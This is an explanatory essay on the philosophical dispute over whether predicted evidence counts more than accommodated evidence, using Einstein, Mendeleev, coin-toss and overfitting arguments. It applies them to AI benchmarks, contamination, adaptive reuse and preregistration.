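# Prediction, accommodation and how much held-out tests of AI should count

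## What is the difference between predicting a result and accommodating it?

In the philosophy of science, a theory predicts a result when the result follows from the theory and the people who built the theory did not use the result to do so. A theory accommodates a result when they built or adjusted it to fit that result. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. Philosophers have argued over this view since at least the 1840s, mostly with examples from astronomy, optics and chemistry. The argument also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers and their critics base many of their claims about AI systems on test results, and they can often change the system, the claim or the test after seeing the results.

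Suppose two teams each announce that their AI model scored 90% on a public chemistry test. Before anyone ran the test, the first team stopped changing its model and wrote down its claim that the model had learned undergraduate chemistry and would score at least 85%. The second team ran the test early and got 70%. It then read through the mistakes, added training material on the weak topics, reworded the instructions given with each question, and ran the test again. After thirty rounds of this, it reached 90%. It had first claimed that its model understood chemistry in general, but narrowed the claim to undergraduate chemistry after seeing which questions the model still got wrong. Are the two scores equally good evidence that each team's model knows undergraduate chemistry?

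In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, the philosopher Eric Christian Barnes starts from a similar case without computers. Two financial advisors explain the same five years of price changes equally well, but one gave the explanation before the five years began and the other gave it after they ended. Many people would rather give their money to the advisor who spoke first, though one might insist that the advisors are on equal ground because both accounts fit the same data.

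In 2003 the philosopher Roger White defined accommodation and prediction in a way that both sides of the dispute can accept. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) starts from these definitions. Suppose a theory T entails a datum D, and D is true. T accommodates D if T's makers constructed it precisely in order to entail D, and predicts D if they did not construct it to entail D. Neither definition involves time. Both require D to be true, so a failed forecast is not a prediction in this sense.

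### Unknown evidence and unused evidence

In everyday speech, a prediction comes before the event. Philosophers call evidence temporally novel for a theory if nobody knew of the evidence when the theory's makers proposed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos both used this notion, but most philosophers have since given it up because it seems absurd that the weight of an observation should depend on when someone made it. If an astronomer had made the same observation a month earlier and left it in a drawer, the theory would agree with it just as well. Philosophers usually replace temporal novelty with use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if the theory's makers did not use it to build the theory, even if they knew of it.

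The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, shifts slightly with every revolution. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 seconds of arc of this shift per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Newton's theory of gravity left about 45 seconds, give or take 5, unexplained, and astronomers had known of the discrepancy for over half a century when Albert Einstein took it up. In November 1915, as Janssen and Renn (2021) recount in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, Einstein derived 43 seconds from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. The evidence was old, so it was not temporally novel, but on the usual account it was use-novel because Einstein did not build the theory to fit it.

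The formula makes this concrete. General relativity gives a shift per revolution of

3πA / (a(1 − e²)),

where A depends on the Sun's mass and the strength of gravity, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. Astronomers had values for all of these that did not depend on the unexplained shift. The formula therefore left Einstein no free number to turn until 43 came out. He told the mathematician David Hilbert that he had derived the shift without any guiding hypotheses, according to Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*.

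From 1907, Einstein hoped that a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's motion. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift from a draft of the theory, whose formula had 1.25π in place of 3π, and got 18 seconds. He kept quiet about the figure and went on working on the draft. After abandoning it two years later, he listed the 18 seconds among his reasons, as Janssen and Renn point out. Weinstein emphasizes the draft's failure to handle rotation, which Einstein saw as connected to the Mercury problem. Either way, Mercury seems to have helped him reject the draft but not to have determined any term in the equations that replaced it.

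It is hard to say whether Einstein "used" Mercury's motion in building general relativity. The philosopher Elie Zahar, who introduced the example in 1973, defined a novel fact as one that was not part of the problem the theory was built to solve. Mercury fits that definition badly, since Einstein had wanted to explain its motion from the start. Michael Gardner later separated Zahar's definition from use-novelty, under which a fact is novel as long as the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Even with that distinction, the case remains in dispute. *State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, lists Zahar on one side and John Earman and Clark Glymour on the other. The same difficulty arises when an AI team never trains its model on a test but drops every version that scores badly on it.

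Use-novelty is harder to check than dates because it depends on how somebody used a known fact. A theorist who knows the answer may steer towards it without noticing.

### Whewell, Mill and Popper

The Cambridge polymath William Whewell held that a theory should predict things not yet observed, and that doing so supports it more than explaining known facts does. He argued that a successful prediction is unsurprising if the theory is true but "quite unaccountable" if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* quotes that phrase and gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 where calculations from Newton's theory had placed it. That would have been a near miracle had the theory been false. Whewell gave still more weight to what he called consilience, in which a theory explains facts of a different kind from those it was made for, as Newton's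 law of gravity explained the motions of planets, falling bodies and the tides.

John Stuart Mill sharply disagreed. He wrote in 1843 that fulfilled predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and that scientific thinkers should not set much store by them. His example was the wave theory of light, which then described light as a vibration in an invisible fluid called the ether. Mill argued that if the laws of light already agree with the laws of such vibrations in many respects, one more agreement is no surprise and does not prove that the ether exists. His caution about the ether was sound, since physicists later gave it up and kept much of the mathematics of waves.

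Whewell compared the scientist to someone who copies a long inscription with its last few letters covered and guesses those letters correctly. He thought such a person must have understood the inscription. Mill replied that a mistaken reading that fitted all the visible letters would very likely fit the few hidden ones too. Their disagreement therefore depends on how many of the wrong readings that fit the visible letters would fail on the hidden ones. If hardly any would fail, uncovering the letters tests very little. John Maynard Keynes later took Mill's side and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

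Popper wanted predictions to be risky. In the lecture *Science* (1957), he recalls Vienna in 1919, where admirers of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler saw every case they met as confirming the two men's psychological theories. Freud's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save a child, the first by repression and the second by sublimation. Adler's theory could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory excluded, and concluded that this apparent strength was a weakness. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc, and astronomers could look for the effect during an eclipse. If they had found no bending, the theory would have been refuted. Popper thought a confirmation should count only if, without the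 theory, we would have expected a result incompatible with the theory.

Popper's rule requires a theory to risk failure. Whewell thought that striking successes could show a theory to be true, but Popper denied that they made it even probable, and allowed only that a theory that survives its tests may be tentatively accepted. Scientists do not always follow Popper's rule. Einstein kept his draft theory after it gave 18 seconds for Mercury, and Janssen and Renn call this perfectly rational, because a theory that explains part of a gap is disappointing but not plainly refuted. The historian Stephen Brush argues, in a passage that *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010) discusses, that general relativity was already widely accepted before the eclipse because it explained Mercury's motion, which everybody already knew about.

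### Strong and weak predictivism

Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better than accommodation in itself, while weak predictivism holds that prediction is only a sign of something else that matters. That could be freedom from overfitting, which Hitchcock and Sober treat as the key to the whole problem in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. A model overfits when it fits the accidents of a data set along with its regularities, so that it performs worse on new data.

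Weak and strong predictivists disagree when an outsider can directly check the other thing that prediction is supposed to indicate. If an examiner runs both chemistry models on several thousand fresh questions of the same kind that neither team has seen, a weak predictivist who cares about overfitting would have little further interest in how each team reached 90%. A strong predictivist would still give the first team's claim some extra credit because the team made it beforehand.

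The main complaint against predictivism is that it makes the scientist's biography relevant to assessing the science. What Einstein knew or hoped for in 1907 seems to have no bearing on whether his equations are right. Barnes calls the view that such facts do matter biographicalism, and thinks it is why many philosophers reject predictivism outright. Weak predictivists can reply more easily, by agreeing that biography has no importance of its own and treating it as a clue when nobody can see directly whether a theory fits too closely or rests on hidden adjustments. White defends a strong version, arguing that even fully informed scientists cannot be certain how reliable their own methods of choosing theories are. Predictivists of both kinds now mostly accept, as Douglas and Magnus note, that accommodated evidence gives some support, and argue only that predicted evidence gives more.

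### Training, testing and benchmarks

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a question, and returns an output, such as a label or an answer. In training, a program runs the model on many examples, called the training data, and gradually changes the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Machine-learning researchers call every output a "prediction", even when the model was already trained on that example. This usage is older than the question discussed here and doesn't help answer it.

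A model can do well on its training data by memorising details of individual examples. Developers therefore keep some examples, called a held-out test set, out of training and use them only to measure the finished model. Pizzochero and Ratti, for instance, trained a model to recognise breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. They had ten slides from one hospital, each cut into many small patches. They trained the model on patches from eight slides and tested it on patches from the other two.

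A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. This lets developers check their scores on the same test repeatedly and choose their next model accordingly, as the second chemistry team did, which is called adaptive reuse. It can also lead to contamination, in which test questions or answers, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Contamination is hard to rule out because developers train language models on enormous quantities of web text, and whoever runs the test usually does not know what that text contained. A weaker model may therefore score higher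 than a stronger one just because its training prepared it better for the test.

Contamination also shows why the difference between unknown and unused evidence matters for AI. A new model's score is always temporally novel, because nobody knows it until someone runs the test. But if the answer key was in the training data, the answers have already been used in training. This is the reverse of the Mercury case, where the evidence was old but, on the usual account, unused.

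Researchers can partly guard against adjustments to the claim through preregistration, in which they publicly fix their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they see the results. The first chemistry team did something close to this when it wrote down its claim and its expected score, though a private note would convince fewer people than a public one. Preregistration still depends on researchers being honest about what they did beforehand. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who gathers evidence in secret, adjusts her theory to it, and then announces as a prediction that the same evidence will turn up. Her announcement would carry the correct date, but that date wouldn't show what she had seen before she made the claim public.

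### The model, the claim and the test

In Einstein's case, general relativity yields the figure of 43 seconds and is also the theory whose truth physicists want to determine. A trained AI model yields answers, but it is not true or false in the way a theory is. Instead, people make claims about the model that can be true or false, e.g. that it knows undergraduate chemistry or that it will refuse dangerous requests. The test is a third thing, made up of a choice of questions and a rule for marking them. People can adjust the model, the claim or the test to fit either of the others.

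The second chemistry team did this twice. It fitted its model to the test by training on topics where the model had failed, and it fitted its claim to the results by narrowing "chemistry" to "undergraduate chemistry". A critic might instead fit the test to the model, by trying thousands of questions and publishing only the two hundred it got wrong as a test of chemical understanding.

These adjustments weaken the evidence in different ways, and some don't weaken it at all. All training fits a model to data, but a model trained on millions of worked sums may really be able to add. The claim that it can add may even be a prediction in White's sense, if whoever made the claim had not seen the results that now support it. Conversely, a developer who has left a model unchanged for a year can still tailor a claim about it to last week's scores. Whether a result was predicted therefore depends on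 which of the three was fixed, and before which results.

The table sorts four kinds of AI evidence this way. A post-hoc test is one that someone designed or chose after learning how the tested models behave. An explanation of internals is an account of what the parts of a trained model compute.

| Kind of evidence | What plays the part of the theory | What the evidence is | What could have been fitted to what |
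|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The claim that the model has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure | The model's marked answers to a fixed set of questions | The model to the test, through contamination or adaptive reuse; the claim to the score, through rewording after the results |
| Post-hoc test | The claim that the model has, or lacks, some ability or tendency | The model's behaviour on questions chosen after people had seen how it behaves | The test to the model, by keeping the questions that gave the wanted result; the claim to the failures or successes already seen |
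| Capability forecast | A trend or argument about what future models will do, and when | Later scores or events, compared with the forecast | The trend to past scores; the reading of a vague forecast to what happened; later models to the benchmark in the forecast |
| Explanation of internals | The account of what some part of the model computes | Activity inside the model, and what happens to its outputs when researchers alter that part | The explanation to the examples that suggested it; the choice of test examples to the explanation |

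## Why might a successful prediction count for more?

Weak predictivists have to say what a successful prediction is a sign of. One answer is that the people who made it have a reliable method of reaching the truth. Maher (1988) derived this answer from probability theory in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* and introduced it with two stories about a coin.

### Calling coin tosses in advance

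In the first story, a subject watches 99 tosses of a coin that seems normal and writes down the results, which look random. When an experimenter asks her for the outcomes of the first 100 tosses, she reads back those 99 and predicts heads for the 100th. In the second story, another subject lists 100 outcomes before anyone tosses the coin, with heads as the last. The first 99 tosses come out exactly as he listed them. Both subjects give the same list, and the same 99 tosses match it. Yet the people Maher talked to gave the 100th toss about an even chance of landing heads in the first story, and thought heads almost certain in the second.

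Bayes' theorem shows where the difference comes from. The odds on a claim after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Let the claim be that the second subject has a perfectly reliable method of calling tosses, and let the alternative be that he is guessing. Suppose we start by giving the reliable method a probability of one in a million. A reliable method would certainly get all 99 tosses right, while a guesser would do so with probability (1/2)⁹⁹. The odds on a reliable method are now about

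10⁻⁶ × 2⁹⁹ ≈ 6 × 10²³ to 1.

The first subject would have read back the 99 results correctly whether or not she could predict tosses. So the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds that she can predict them stay at one in a million.

Far fewer tosses would change our minds. Ten correct calls raise the odds to only about one in a thousand, but twenty make them roughly even and thirty make them about a thousand to one. Someone who started at one in a trillion would need forty correct calls to reach even odds.

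The next step goes from the method to the hypothesis. Let p be the probability, after the 99 tosses, that the subject's method is reliable, and let δ be the probability that the call for the 100th toss is right if the method is no better than chance. The call is then right with probability

p + (1 − p)δ.

For an ordinary coin δ is 1/2, so the first subject's call of heads has a probability of 0.5000005 and the second subject's is almost exactly 1. Subtracting one from the other gives the size of the advantage:

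(1 − δ) × (p after prediction − p after accommodation).

The advantage disappears if prediction does nothing to raise p, and it also disappears if δ is already 1.

This gives Bayesians, who measure support by changes in probability, a reply to an argument against predictivism. The argument is that the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, so it cannot matter whether anybody knew the evidence beforehand. Maher accepts the premise but points out that our total evidence can include the fact that somebody predicted the result, which is evidence about the method. He concludes that how scientists discovered a hypothesis can affect how far we should believe it, which most philosophers of science had long denied.

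In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) counts twelve assumptions in Maher's proof. Some only simplify the mathematics, such as the assumption that a method is either perfect or no better than chance. Maher dropped that one in 1990 and still got the result. Others limit when the result holds. If we are already sure that a method is reliable, or sure that it is random, we learn nothing more about it from its success with 99 tosses, and the advantage of prediction disappears. The choice between the two procedures must also carry no information about the outcome. Suppose the experimenter secretly makes all 100 tosses first, shows the subject 99 of them if the last one was heads, and otherwise asks for predictions. A subject who is asked to predict and calls heads on the last toss is certain to be wrong, however well the first 99 calls went.

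### Mendeleev's missing elements

Maher thinks chemists reasoned this way about Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged 62 elements by atomic weight, found gaps in the pattern, and described in detail three undiscovered elements that would fill them. Chemists were sceptical, but when the first of the three, gallium, was discovered, their confidence in the other two predictions rose markedly. The Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, after the second element, scandium, had been discovered but before the third, germanium, was found in 1886.

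Maher argues that two more elements, added to 62, were too few to change chemists' minds about germanium by themselves. He thinks the two discoveries raised chemists' opinion of Mendeleev's method of looking for patterns in the properties of the elements. Their opinion of this approach had been low. When John Newlands presented a similar scheme to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order.

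Maher calls this the only plausible explanation, which seems too strong. The discoveries of gallium and scandium tested whether gaps in the table stand for real elements, which the original 62 elements could not do. A chemist who gave no thought to Mendeleev's reliability might still have become more confident about the third gap after seeing two of them filled. It is also hard to tell what persuaded people. Douglas and Magnus point out that the table both made striking predictions and neatly organised known facts, and that historians and philosophers still disagree about which impressed chemists more. Some of Mendeleev's other predictions were wrong.

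### One lucky caller in a crowd

Eric Barnes raised a difficulty for the coin story, which Douglas and Magnus retell. If enough people try to predict coin tosses, someone who gets a long run right looks more like a lottery winner than an expert.

Suppose a million people each call twenty coin tosses, and the chance that at least one of them has a reliable method is one in a million. We then hear that somebody got all twenty right. If everyone is guessing, the chance that at least one person gets all twenty right is about 61%. The likelihood ratio is only 1 divided by 0.61, so the odds that someone has a method rise from one in a million to about 1.6 in a million. If we had picked one person beforehand, with the same one-in-a-million chance of having a method, and that person had called all twenty correctly, the odds would have risen to about even.

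So how much a prediction should count depends on how many people were making predictions and how we came to hear of this one, as well as on the number of correct calls. Luck is very unlikely to explain the success in Maher's example, because even if everyone on Earth guessed the 99 coin tosses, there would be almost no chance of a perfect list, but few predictions in science are that specific.

### When the tosses alternate

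In 2001 the philosopher Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Lange imagined that the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. One subject predicts these results and the other observes them, and both expect the pattern to continue at the 100th toss. It seems we would now be about as confident in the second subject as in the first.

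Lange attributed the difference in Maher's original example to what Nelson Goodman called an arbitrary conjunction, rather than to prediction itself. An arbitrary conjunction is a statement whose parts have so little to do with one another that evidence for one part does not support the rest. An example is the statement that 17 is prime, the sun contains helium and 3 August 2017 was a Thursday. Confirming the date gives us no evidence about the sun. A list of 100 random-looking tosses appears to be an arbitrary conjunction too, so 99 correct items do not support the last one. But if somebody writes the list in advance and the first 99 items come true, we start to suspect that something we have not noticed connects the items. In an alternating list, the connection is obvious without a successful prediction.

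The formula for the size of the advantage suggests that Lange's example does not refute Maher. After 99 alternating tosses, we would no longer regard the coin as ordinary. The 100th toss will very probably continue the pattern, whoever is calling and however poor their method, so δ is close to 1. The factor (1 − δ) is then close to zero, and prediction confers hardly any advantage. Maher's proof explicitly assumes that δ is less than 1. But Lange's example shows that a good method of prediction counts for much less as evidence when the data already make the regularity plain.

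Lange's account also addresses how closely a theory's parts are connected, which Maher's leaves in the background. A theory built to fit known facts tends to have loosely connected parts, while one that correctly predicts new facts is usually more unified. For example, Hendrik Lorentz had a theory of electricity and magnetism that involved an ether. When experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, Lorentz added the hypothesis that moving bodies contract along their direction of motion. Evidence for either the contraction or the rest of the theory gave no support to the other. Lange argues that this is essentially why Einstein rejected the addition as ad hoc, i.e. made up for the occasion.

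John Worrall rejects both accounts in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*. He argues that Maher gives no scientifically significant reason why the order of theory and evidence should matter. He thinks Maher's view is best understood as a less well formulated version of Worrall's own, in which the important question is whether scientists needed the evidence to fix an adjustable number in the theory. He also thinks Lange's appeal to arbitrary conjunctions fails.

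### Fudging

Peter Lipton's explanation is that a theorist who needs her theory to fit a known result has a motive to bend the theory, or the further assumptions that connect it with observation. She may do this without noticing. The theory then fits the result but is less simple, or some part of it fits poorly with the rest. A theorist who does not know the result cannot bend her theory towards it. So, other things being equal, we should be more suspicious of a theory when we learn that it accommodated its evidence.

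The theory of phlogiston is an example of a bad fit. It held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston, but chemists found that some substances gain weight when they burn. Some defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This explained the gain, but it conflicted with the general belief that substances do not have negative weight, and with the fact that many things lose weight when they burn.

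One objection is that how the theorist arrived at a theory is irrelevant, because if fudging makes the theory worse, a critic should be able to point to the damage in the theory itself, as we can with negative weight. Lipton replied that scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory has been fudged. The person who made an adjustment may find it natural while colleagues see it as a patch, and even the colleagues may miss something. Knowing that the theorist was trying to reach a particular result is therefore useful evidence that the theory is worse than it looks.

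This reply is plausible for theories with many assumptions, which can be adjusted in many small ways. It has little force for a simple generalisation, such as that all sparrows of a certain species sing a particular song, because there is almost nothing to adjust. Lipton gave no way of measuring how much fudging a theory contains. His argument also depends on scientists failing fairly often to notice fudging, but he had little direct evidence of how often this happens. If they usually noticed, they could discount the theory for its visible faults and would gain little from asking when its author learned of the evidence.

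### White's archer

Many people have defended prediction with a different argument. If a theorist built her theory to fit a fact, that explains why the theory fits. If she did not, only the theory's truth could explain the fit, so we should believe the theory.

This argument is flawed. A theory entails a fact as a matter of logic, just as 12 is divisible by 3, and neither the theorist's intentions nor the theory's truth makes it do so. The two explanations are also compatible, because a theory built to fit a fact can still be true.

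Roger White repaired the argument in 2003 by changing what needs explaining. In his version, we should ask why this theorist chose a theory that entails the fact. Perhaps she designed the theory to do so, or perhaps the way she chose it was reliably aimed at the truth, as a good archer's shots are reliably aimed at a target. If we know that she did not design the theory around the fact, her success is evidence of good aim. If we know that she did, her success is no evidence about her aim, because we would expect it from good and bad theorists alike.

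Suppose, using made-up numbers, that without using the fact, a theorist with good aim would choose a theory entailing it four times out of five, and one with poor aim would do so one time in ten. A success then multiplies the odds that a theorist has good aim by eight. If both designed their theories to entail the fact, both would always succeed, so a success would leave the odds unchanged. That result follows from the definition of design, but the factor of eight depends on how hard it was to choose a theory that entailed the fact. If almost any theory in the field would have entailed it, even a theorist with poor aim would usually succeed.

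White's argument is close to Maher's, with the theorist's judgment in place of a method for calling coins. White nevertheless presents it as a defence of strong predictivism, because even a fully informed evaluator would be unsure how reliable that judgment was. If she knew exactly, she would learn nothing more about it from a successful prediction, and the advantage White attributes to prediction would disappear, as it does in Maher's account. White's argument therefore seems related to the weak accounts.

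### Endorsing a theory before the evidence

Barnes thinks we should focus on the evidence on which a theorist endorsed a theory, not on how she built it. In his sense, a scientist endorses a theory when she publicly gives it a probability at least as high as the evaluator's own, and high enough that her reputation would benefit if its predictions came true. A known consequence of the theory is novel for her if she gave it this probability without relying on observations of that consequence.

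Barnes's definition can give a different result from the usual one. Suppose a computer generates thousands of formulas at random, and a scientist picks out the one that happens to match a certain measurement. The measurement is use-novel in the strict sense, because nobody used it to build the formula. But the scientist had no reason to endorse the formula until she compared it with the measurement, so Barnes would not count the measurement as predicted. Suppose instead that a chemist builds a theory around a known melting point, later finds independent reasons for the theory, and endorses it for those reasons alone. Barnes would count the melting point as predicted, although she used it to build the theory. Under his definition, prediction also comes in degrees, because people can endorse a theory more or less strongly.

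Barnes argues that a scientist's endorsement of a theory matters to others because we often treat experts' opinions as evidence. When a competent scientist endorses a theory before anyone has checked one of its consequences, her endorsement suggests that she has good reasons for it, perhaps including background beliefs that she has not spelled out. If the consequence turns out to be true, this supports both the theory and the background beliefs that led her to it. A scientist who endorses the theory because she has already observed the consequence does not put her background beliefs to this test.

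Barnes uses two imaginary cases to show that the effect doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. An evaluator called Eva compares Peter, who endorses a theory without having observed one of its consequences, with Alex, who endorses it partly because he has observed that consequence. Both reason correctly from what they know. Barnes makes them as similar as possible, either by having them agree on how strongly the observation supports the theory or by having them agree on how probable the theory is in the end. Either way, Eva ends up more confident in the theory in Peter's case.

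John Maynard Keynes had used a similar observation to reject predictivism. He argued that someone who proposes a theory before seeing the evidence normally has other grounds for it, and that those grounds and the later evidence together make the theory credible. If the theory was only a guess, the "lucky fact" that it came first adds nothing. Barnes and Keynes agree that earlier grounds matter, and seem to disagree mainly about whose point of view to take. If Eva could list and weigh all of Peter's reasons, she could follow Keynes and ignore the order of events. Otherwise, Peter's early endorsement is one of her few clues that he has good reasons, and his success is evidence that they were sound.

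### Penny, Annie and overfitting

Measurements contain errors, so a curve flexible enough to pass through every point on a graph fits the errors too, which is called overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober use overfitting to explain when prediction is better than accommodation and when it isn't. In their example, two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, end up with the same data. Penny proposes her model after seeing only the first part, D1, and then uses it to predict the rest, D2, very accurately. Annie proposes hers after seeing all the data. Whose model should we expect to do better on further data?

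The answer depends on what we know about the models and on how the two scientists chose them. Hitchcock and Sober compare models using a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. Here a model is a family of curves, such as all straight lines, with one or more adjustable numbers. The Akaike score of a model M is

log Pr(data | L(M)) − k,

where L(M) is the curve in the family that fits the data best and k is the number of adjustable numbers. The first term is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that this curve gives to the data, and it is higher the closer the fit. Under certain assumptions the score is an unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data from the same source.

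Suppose the best straight line has a log-likelihood of −14, and the best curve from a family with ten adjustable numbers has a log-likelihood of −10. The curve fits the data better, but in large samples each unnecessary adjustable number raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit on average by fitting errors, and lowers it by about half a unit on new data. We therefore subtract one unit for each adjustable number. The straight line has two, its slope and its height, so it scores −14 − 2 = −16. The curve scores −10 − 10 = −20, so we should expect the straight line to predict better. Even if the true relation were a straight line, we would expect the curve's eight extra numbers to improve the fit by about four units, and they improved it by no more than that.

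With this score, Hitchcock and Sober work through five situations that differ in what an evaluator knows.

| What the evaluator knows | Which model to prefer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Penny and Annie proposed the same model, but not which model it is | Neither | One model will do equally well on new data whoever proposed it |
| Both models | The one with the higher Akaike score | The score already combines closeness of fit with complexity |
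| Neither model, but both scientists fitted the data they had exactly | Penny's | Both have probably overfitted, but Penny cannot have overfitted D2, which she did not have |
| Neither model, but both scientists chose by the Akaike score | Annie's | Annie guarded against overfitting and had more data to work with |
| Neither the models nor how the scientists chose them | Penny's | Penny's success with D2 is evidence that she did not overfit D1, and there is no similar evidence about Annie |

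Prediction therefore gives Penny an advantage in only two of the five situations, and in both the evaluator has not seen the models. Once the evaluator can calculate the scores, Penny's successful prediction is irrelevant. If both scientists took precautions against overfitting, Annie's model is likely to be more accurate, because she used all the data and so could estimate the curve more precisely. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often each situation occurs in science.

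Their argument about unknown methods relies on two likelihood inequalities, each comparing how probable something is under two different suppositions. The philosopher Wang-Yen Lee objects that there is no good reason to accept the second inequality, and that the argument has a surprising implication in favour of accommodation.

Penny's success is evidence against overfitting only if an overfitted model would probably have failed on D2. If D1 was already very large, a flexible curve and a simple one may be almost identical over the range of D2, and both would have predicted it well. The usual practice in the field also matters. If nine out of ten scientists routinely guard against overfitting, Annie and Penny probably both did. In that case Annie's larger data set gives her the better model, and Penny's success would have to outweigh that advantage.

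### Can the score replace prediction?

Douglas and Magnus accept that prediction becomes less important for guarding against overfitting as data accumulate, but deny that the Akaike score makes prediction unnecessary. The score can be trusted only if its assumptions hold, and calculating it cannot show that they do. If a model chosen by its score then predicts new data well, that is some evidence that the scientist applied the score properly.

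It is also unclear which numbers should count as adjustable. The flexible curve in the example has ten adjustable numbers and a log-likelihood of −10. Someone could fix nine of those numbers at their best-fitting values and count only the tenth as adjustable. The curve would be the same, but k would fall from ten to one and the score would rise from −20 to −11, well above the straight line's −16. This is cheating if the nine values came from the same data, but sometimes a theory gives good independent reasons for fixing a number, and the formula has no rule for telling the two cases apart. Relabelling the numbers would not change how badly the curve predicts new data.

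Most scientific theories don't come as families of curves. It is unclear how many adjustable numbers Newton's mechanics has, for instance, because that depends on which forces and bodies one includes. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that a theory's basic commitments, such as whether the Sun or the Earth is at the centre, can be treated as the model, and the details as its adjustable parts. Douglas and Magnus think the score has little use at that level, and that successful predictions are a more practical check on whether theorists have adjusted their theories too much. Parameter counts are also of limited use for neural networks, because large ones often have more parameters than training examples and still do well on new examples. Developers therefore rely on held-out tests instead.

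### What the evaluator cannot see

On all these accounts, a successful prediction is useful to someone who lacks other information. The evaluator does not know how reliable the method is in Maher's account, cannot see every adjustment in the theory in Lipton's, and does not know the models or how the two scientists chose them in Hitchcock and Sober's. If the missing information became available, a successful prediction would lose some or all of its special value. Dellsén describes weak predictivism in these terms and stresses that successful prediction is a fallible sign. For instance, if we know that a hypothesis came from a random process, its success does not suggest a reliable method, and if we know that its parts are unrelated, its success does not make them a unified theory.

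Some philosophers think this makes prediction rather unimportant. Robin Collins and David Harker argue that theories should be judged by how well they explain and unify the facts, and that prediction is only a rough indicator of this. Harker also asks why anyone should prefer it to other rough indicators, such as the reputation of the theory's author. Douglas and Magnus reply that scientists disagree about how explanatory or unified a theory is, but can usually agree on whether a prediction came true. They add that authors earn part of their reputation through successful predictions, so the two indicators are not independent. They think prediction can indicate several virtues at once, and that no single measure could replace it while scientists are still developing a theory.

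Dellsén argues that accommodation can also count in a hypothesis's favour, because it gives us a reason to trust the data. A scientist already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to manipulate or invent results that fit it. She has less need to do so if she is designing the hypothesis around existing results, because she can adjust the hypothesis instead. Learning that she accommodated the data should therefore make us a little more confident that the data are genuine, which supports the hypothesis. This advantage can exist alongside the advantages of prediction, and which is larger depends on the case. Knowing that she accommodated the data would matter little to someone who had supervised the measurements, just as Penny's success matters little to someone who can calculate both Akaike scores.

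## When do results already known count just as much?

Results that people already knew can support a claim as strongly as a successful prediction. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, illustrates this with the bombing of the World Trade Center in New York in February 1993. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, but they all called after the first news reports, which made their claims much less credible. Within a week, investigators had found a mangled piece of the van that carried the bomb, read an identification number under the soot, and traced the man who had rented the van.

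The callers and the investigators all fitted their claims to facts they already knew. Anyone who had heard the news could have made one of the calls, guilty or not. But the investigators probably would not have traced the number to this man if someone else had rented the van. Mayo thinks this difference matters and the order of events does not.

### Keynes's explanation in numbers

A numerical example illustrates Keynes's point that people who make predictions usually have other grounds for their claims. Suppose a physicist derives a claim from a well-tested theory, which gives it a 20% probability before anyone checks it. Her colleague notices a pattern in some old measurements and makes a claim that nothing else supports, so its initial probability is only 1%. Each claim then agrees with evidence that is sixteen times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds on the physicist's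 claim rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a probability of 80%, while those on her colleague's rise from 1:99 to 16:99, or about 14%.

The evidence multiplied both odds by sixteen, so prediction added nothing. But anyone who compares only the final probabilities may attribute the gap between them to prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Peter Achinstein similarly thinks that the apparent advantage of prediction comes from other factors, such as the procedure used to select the evidence.

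Not every philosopher accepts my example's assumption that old measurements can support the colleague's claim as strongly as new ones support the physicist's.

### Giere's argument and Howson's urn

In the 1980s the philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts give no support to a hypothesis built to fit them, because such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". One of his examples was the wave theory of light that the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered for a prize in 1818. Physicists already knew the pattern of bright and dark bands that appears beside the shadow of a straight edge. Giere says that Fresnel was unwilling to consider any model that got this pattern wrong, so whatever model he put forward would have fitted the bands, even if it was badly mistaken.

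Taken literally, this view has odd consequences. Dellsén imagines a hypothesis that has correctly predicted a long series of results. A scientist then modifies it to cover one further result, making sure it still fits the earlier ones. Since she designed the new version to fit all the results, none of them would support it. The old version would keep all its support, although it covers less and may conflict with the latest result.

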